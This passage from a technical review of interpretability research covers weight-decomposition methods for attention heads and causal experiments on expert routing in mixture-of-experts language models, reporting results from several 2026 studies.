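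They applied the method, VPD, to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position.

A piece of a query matrix can span all the heads in a layer. In layer 1, one query piece and one key piece are active on nearly every token and together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing their joint contribution to the attention scores eliminated this attention in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong. The heads mostly read different parts of the residual stream, so sharing the behaviour may let the layer copy more information than one head could. But each head's attention to recent tokens is easy to see by itself, so this probably isn't the missing example of superposition.

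The decomposition is still approximate. Keeping only the pieces marked as needed raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off, which is about the loss it had after 8% to 12% of its training. Twenty steps of adversarial search changed the output moderately, but 160 steps changed it drastically, so some pieces that the method marks as unnecessary must matter in combination.

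A small circuit can give a misleading explanation of a prediction. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six pieces alone raised this to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could restore any combination of the other pieces. A circuit of 150 pieces kept it at 0.443 under the same kind of test. The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but they leave out the parts of the model that suppress other answers.

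In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) question whether VPD scales. Their method, ASPD, ties each piece of a matrix to an activation feature and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output. They then showed a language model four examples that activated a piece and one that did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

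| Matrix | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, MLP | 68% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP | 62% | 29% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 57% | 60% | 22% |

Cao and colleagues tested one matrix per model and ran the competing method, VPD, themselves, so a better-tuned VPD might do better. In Braun and colleagues' small model, VPD's pieces scored about as well as transcoder features after weak activations were filtered out, but similar filtering did not help VPD on the two larger models. On the only attention matrix compared, a transcoder was as interpretable as ASPD, but ASPD allowed more selective edits. With ASPD, removing the pieces linked to one feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random pieces, compared with 2.5 times for the transcoder.

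ASPD also recovered parts of the indirect object circuit from the weights. In S-inhibition head 8.6, removing one query piece and one key piece greatly reduced the attention that the circuit depends on. The pieces were not always specific enough. In induction head 5.5, Cao and colleagues found a piece for tokens that follow any name, but the circuit requires the token that follows "John".

### Where rank-one pieces fall short

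Autoencoders, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all write each unit's output along one direction. This works for a behaviour that always adds the same thing, such as predicting a closing bracket. But an induction head has to copy whatever it finds. If it can copy 50 independent directions, its OV circuit needs a rank of at least 50, and a rank-one method has to divide it into at least 50 units. He et al. list separate Lorsa heads for induction on "ve", on last names and on abbreviations. Each is easy to label, but the separate labels make it harder to see that one rule may cover them all.

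No standard number of dimensions seems to solve the problem. Jermyn and colleagues grouped transcoder features that use nearly the same combination of heads, because such features may be parts of one larger behaviour. They expected many small groups and a few large ones, but group sizes varied smoothly, with no natural boundary between narrow and broad behaviours.

Matching queries to keys is harder still. Jermyn and colleagues could not accurately rebuild attention patterns from a reasonable number of active pairs of single directions. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more did not help. They suspect that rank-one pieces are the wrong form for this part of a head. Parameter decomposition can combine its rank-one pieces into larger components, but Braun and colleagues' grouping method compares pieces only at the same token position,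 so it could fail to group an induction head's query and key pieces, which act at different positions.

Behaviours may also span several layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the value vectors of two layers that contain clear induction heads. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error, which suggests that the layers share some of their content. A method that splits one layer at a time would count the shared part twice.

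The line-width head would be a good test for all of these methods because its three jobs are already known. Luger and colleagues propose finding weights for three separate heads, each doing one of these jobs, and checking that their combined output matches the original head's.

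## Routing to experts in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, many layers replace the single MLP assumed in earlier sections with a set of separate networks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. This lets the model have far more parameters without much more computation per token. It also means that a patch may change the output by changing which experts run.

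### Routers and top-k selection

A router, usually a single matrix $W_R$, computes a score for every expert from the token's residual vector. Softmax turns the scores into weights, the $k$ experts with the highest weights run, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs:

$$z = W_R\, x, \qquad g_e = \frac{e^{z_e}}{\sum_{e'} e^{z_{e'}}}, \qquad m(x) = \sum_{e \in T(x)} g_e\, E_e(x)$$

Here $T(x)$ is the set of selected experts and $E_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with 16 layers, has 64 experts per layer and runs eight of them for each token. Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer and runs two. Some models rescale the selected weights so that they add up to 1, and some also have a shared expert that processes every token.

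Expert routing picks a computation for one token at its own position, whereas attention routes information between positions. The two interact because the router reads a vector that attention has already written to. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) gave a small model the word "bank" after "muddy river" and after "The central", and the two occurrences shared at most a third of their experts.

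### How a small patch can swap experts

Suppose a layer has two experts and runs only the one with the higher score. Expert A scores 2.1 and expert B scores 2.0, so A runs with a weight of 0.525. A residual patch lowers A's score by 0.2, to 1.9, so B runs instead, also with a weight of 0.525.

If A's output would add 2 to the logit difference at full weight and B's would subtract 1, switching from A to B lowers the layer's contribution from 1.05 to −0.52. A patch that raised A's score by 0.2 would have increased the contribution only to 1.15. Two patches of the same size can therefore have very different effects, depending on whether they change the order of the scores.

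Attribution patching would miss the swap from expert A to expert B. The gradient at the starting point reflects only how A's weight changes while A keeps running, so the predicted change is −0.10 instead of −1.57. Recomputing the softmax exactly, as AtP\* does for attention, would not fix this, because the model never computed B's output in the unpatched run. An accurate estimate would require repeating the expert selection and running B.

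When eight experts run, a swap usually replaces the one with the lowest weight, so the immediate effect tends to be smaller. But the changed output also enters the residual stream, where it may change expert selection in later layers.

The total change in a layer's output splits into two parts, much as a head's output splits into pattern and value effects. Writing $x'$ for the patched vector and setting $g_e = 0$ for experts that don't run,

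$$m(x') - m(x) = \underbrace{\sum_e (g'_e - g_e)\, E_e(x)}_{\text{routing}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_e g'_e\,\big(E_e(x') - E_e(x)\big)}_{\text{content}}$$

The routing term measures the effect of changing the experts and their weights while keeping their input fixed. The content term measures the effect of changing the input under the new routing, so it includes the interaction between the routing and input changes.

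### Three experiments that separate the effects

| Experiment | What the researcher changes | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Residual patch with expert choice frozen | The residual vector, while every router from that layer on keeps the experts and weights of the unpatched run | The effect of the new content without any rerouting |
| Router-score patch | The router's scores, while the experts in that layer receive their original input | The effect of running other experts, or the same experts with other weights |
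| Expert removal | One selected expert's output, which becomes zero | What that expert contributes under the current routing |

Comparing an ordinary patch with one that keeps the original routing frozen shows how much of the effect depended on rerouting. If the researcher freezes the choice of experts but not their routing weights, the patch can still change how much each expert contributes. Freezing may also give the original experts a vector that the router would never have sent them.

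Another way to remove an expert is to set its score to minus infinity before the selection, so that the next-ranked expert takes its place. The result then measures what the model loses even with a replacement. As with attention knockout, the two versions can give different results.

Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, tested all four combinations of clean or disturbed content with clean or disturbed routing in OLMoE. The disturbance simulated storing attention keys and values in 4 bits to save memory, which slightly changes the residual vectors that the routers receive. The table gives the increase in loss per token over the undisturbed run, in nats (natural-log units).

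| | Clean routing | Disturbed routing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean computation | 0 | 0.0092 |
| Disturbed computation | 0.0582 | 0.0757 |

Changing the routing does almost twice as much damage when the computation is also disturbed (0.0175 compared with 0.0092). A router-score patch in the clean run would therefore have underestimated the damage from rerouting. Rerouting accounted for 23% of the total damage in this run and an average of 31% in five other runs.

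Gu also found that the gap between the weakest selected expert and the strongest unselected one predicts fairly well whether the selection will change (AUC 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but not whether the change will do harm (AUC 0.49). Restoring the clean routing lowered the loss for only 57% of the tokens whose selection changed at the layer tested. A change of experts is therefore a reason to run the frozen patch, but it isn't evidence of a particular effect on the answer.

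*Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) also separated routing from content when comparing runs of the same model with and without a demonstration in the prompt. In three models answering medical questions, the full routing term moved the outputs less than half as much as adding the demonstration did. Random noise of the same size largely reproduced the routing term's effect. The content term's effect depended strongly on its direction, so noise could not reproduce it.

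### Swapping router scores between examples

Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, tested whether routing carries a model's judgement of a reasoning step. The model reads a mathematical solution up to a certain step and judges that step correct or incorrect. They replaced its router scores with scores recorded on another solution, leaving the text unchanged, and let each router select experts from the new scores. They then measured the difference in average log probability per token between the two answers.

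One experiment paired 64 solutions containing a natural error with 64 correct ones and swapped scores at a single layer in three models. The table shows how often the swap changed the selected experts and how far the judgement moved towards the label of the solution that supplied the activations.

| Model | Selection changed, each direction | Shift from router swap | Shift from residual swap |
|---|---|---|---|
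| GPT-OSS-20B | 49 of 64 | −0.006 | 0.042 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 63 of 64 | 0.001 | 0.125 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 61 of 64 | 0.002 | 0.059 |

The router swaps changed which experts were selected in most cases but had no clear average effect on the judgement. All six 95% intervals, one for each model and direction, included zero. This is partly because shifts in individual judgements cancelled out. When Gemma judged an erroneous step with router scores from a correct one, 30 judgements moved one way and 33 the other. The average size of these shifts was 0.11, compared with 0.32 for residual swaps.

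Changing a single layer may also be too small an intervention. In their main experiment, with nine models and 290 pairs, Du and colleagues swapped the scores in every MoE layer at every token of the step. This changed 6% to 23% of the verdicts, depending on the model, while random changes of the same size changed 3% to 11%. Swapping scores at one layer over the same tokens changed at most 2.6%.

Even the larger effect doesn't show that the routers transmit whether a step is correct. Suppose positive scores mean "incorrect", and a model scores an erroneous step at +1 and a correct step at −1. A swap that merely disrupts the model and brings both scores to 0 moves each towards the other's label without transferring any judgement of correctness. The researchers therefore kept the evaluated solution fixed and compared the effects of swapping in router scores from a correct step and from an erroneous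 one, both taken from another problem. The difference was clearly above zero only in GPT-OSS-20B when router scores were swapped at all layers, but in eight of the nine models when residual vectors were swapped at just one layer and the last token.

A linear probe nevertheless predicted correctness from the router scores in all eight models where the researchers tried it, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.88. The router swaps give little sign that the judgement depends on this information. The residual swaps show that the test can detect an effect of correctness, although they also replace much more information than the router swaps do.

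### Removing and restoring single experts

Ternovtsii and Bilak trained models in which single experts are easy to inspect. Each of the eight layers has 1,024 experts, and each expert reads along one direction and writes along another. The router places the token and the experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and selects the experts closest to the token. Multiplying an expert's output direction by the matrix that produces the logits shows which words the expert promotes. For example, one expert promotes "London", "Paris" and "Berlin".

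They then blocked one expert at a time, choosing prompts on which its category of words was likely:

| Category | Change in the category's probability | Change after blocking a random expert |
|---|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% | 0.0% |
| Places | −23.2% | 0.0% |
| Numbers | −0.0% | 0.0% |
| Discourse words, such as "moreover" | −0.4% | −0.0% |

The two near-zero results probably mean that the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts, as the paper suggests. The same explanation weakens the control, because a random expert out of 1,024 is unlikely to run on a given prompt and blocking it should change nothing. A stricter control would block another expert that was running.

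Overwriting the place expert's output direction lowered the probability of place words by 45.8% on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts. The results are good evidence that some of these experts have the effect their label suggests. But the models have only 76 to 84 million parameters, and their experts are much simpler than those in ordinary MoE models.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, used the harder control in two larger models. They added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, then restored the clean output of one MoE layer at the last position. Next, they restored only one expert's contribution and compared it with those of other experts the router had selected in the clean run.

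In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, restoring all of layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90. Restoring expert 69 alone raised it by 0.46, which is 51% of the layer's effect. That was 0.40 more than the average for the other active experts. Using expert 69's contribution from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.03). In Mixtral, restoring layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46, but the chosen expert alone raised it by only 0.10, less than the other active expert did. Restoring the two selected experts together raised it by 0.30 more than other pairs did on average. A layer's effect can therefore come from several experts together, much as the rhyme effect in Gemma-3-27B was spread across five attention heads.

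Lu and colleagues kept the routing fixed while measuring each contribution. An expert that ran only in the clean run counts as contributing zero in the noised run, so the patch adds its whole clean output. The result therefore combines a change in what the expert computed with a change in whether it ran.

### Usage statistics and expert importance

Engineers often shrink MoE models by removing the experts that seem least important, judging by how often the router selects them or how strongly they respond. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such statistics predict what happens when an expert is missing. They used OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with five layers in each and four statistics:

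- how often the router selects the expert
- the average size of the expert's activation
- how much that activation varies
- the expert's average routing weight when selected

This gives 60 combinations of statistic and layer. For each, they ranked the experts running at 200 token positions, then measured the loss with the highest-ranked expert removed and with the lowest-ranked one removed. If the statistic is a good guide, removing the highest-ranked expert should increase the loss more.

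Ranking experts by their average routing weight over the corpus did not reliably predict the damage in any of the 60 combinations after correction for multiple tests, and all the effects were smaller than 0.23 standard deviations. A control that ranked experts by their routing weight at the particular token predicted the damage in OLMoE's last layer (effect 0.231, 95% interval 0.09 to 0.37), but not in the other layers or models.

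The control shows that the test can detect an effect of this size, but the contrast with the 60 null results is narrow. One usage statistic in Qwen had an interval of 0.08 to 0.36, almost the same as the control's. The researchers rejected it because a second statistical test gave weaker support. With 200 positions per combination, they claim only that no statistic was reliably useful, not that the effects are zero.

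Redundancy among experts explains much of the result. In the tested OLMoE layers between 0 and 9, removing the seven highest-weighted of the eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats. In layer 15, the last, removing two raised it by 0.155 nats and removing seven by 0.431. If almost any expert in an early layer is dispensable, a pruning method can work there without identifying the important ones.

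### Explaining why the router chose an expert

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to explain what makes the router select an expert, which is a separate question from how important the expert is. For each expert, the method uses gradients to estimate which features most affect its selection and keeps the top 45. The method then gives a language model passages where each feature is active, some in which the router selected the expert and some in which it didn't, and the model writes one description covering all the features.

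Another language model tests each description by using it to predict whether the expert ran on new passages. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of predicted runs that occurred) and recall (the share of actual runs that were predicted). Always predicting that the expert ran would score 0.26.

| Basis for the prediction | GPT-OSS-20B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 tokens that most often go to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
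| Description from passages ranked by the expert's effect on the residual stream | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Simpler descriptions of experts may fail because each expert responds to features with many different meanings. Lasy and colleagues sorted feature descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 most predictive features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in OLMoE. If an expert had a single speciality, all 20 would fall into one group, while random assignment would spread them across about 16.6. One expert, for example, responds both to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

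They offer two possible reasons. Unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference. Training also usually rewards the router for spreading tokens evenly, which can split a passage on one subject across many experts.

The number of groups partly depends on how finely the researchers divide meanings. A broad field such as medicine could cover several of the 50 groups, so a count of 11 does not mean 11 unrelated specialities. The herbs and preprocessor directives are clearer evidence that some experts have mixed roles. An F1 of 0.49 leaves much of the routing in GPT-OSS-20B unexplained.

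### Do experts have readable specialities?

The results of the audit by Engmann and colleagues and the geometric-routing study by Ternovtsii and Bilak seem to conflict because they tested different claims. Engmann and colleagues tested whether an expert's average use predicts the damage from removing it at an arbitrary token. Ternovtsii and Bilak tested whether an expert that promotes place words matters where a place word is likely. An expert could matter a lot on those few tokens even if its average use is unremarkable.

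The audit is evidence against inferring an expert's importance from how often the router selects it. Frequent selection on Spanish text, for example, doesn't by itself show that the model needs the expert for Spanish. The redundancy in OLMoE's early layers is also a reason not to assume that an expert with a clear label is indispensable.

RouterInterp conflicts more directly with the idea that each expert has one subject. Lasy and colleagues discuss earlier work in which disabling a few experts switched a model's safety refusals on or off. They accept that those experts take part in refusals but add that they may have many other roles. Even in the geometric-routing study, manual inspection found one clear category for only about 15% of the experts, while about 65% were moderately mixed. That study used 1,024 very small experts per layer, compared with 32 in GPT-OSS-20B, which reduced the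 need for one expert to combine subjects.

OLMoE's layer 15 would be a good place to test the two accounts together, because removing experts there measurably worsens performance and Lasy and colleagues have already described what the router responds to. A researcher could choose tokens that match one part of an expert's description, remove that expert, and compare the damage with that from removing another expert active on the same token. Repeating this for each part of the description would show whether an expert with several roles matters in all of them.
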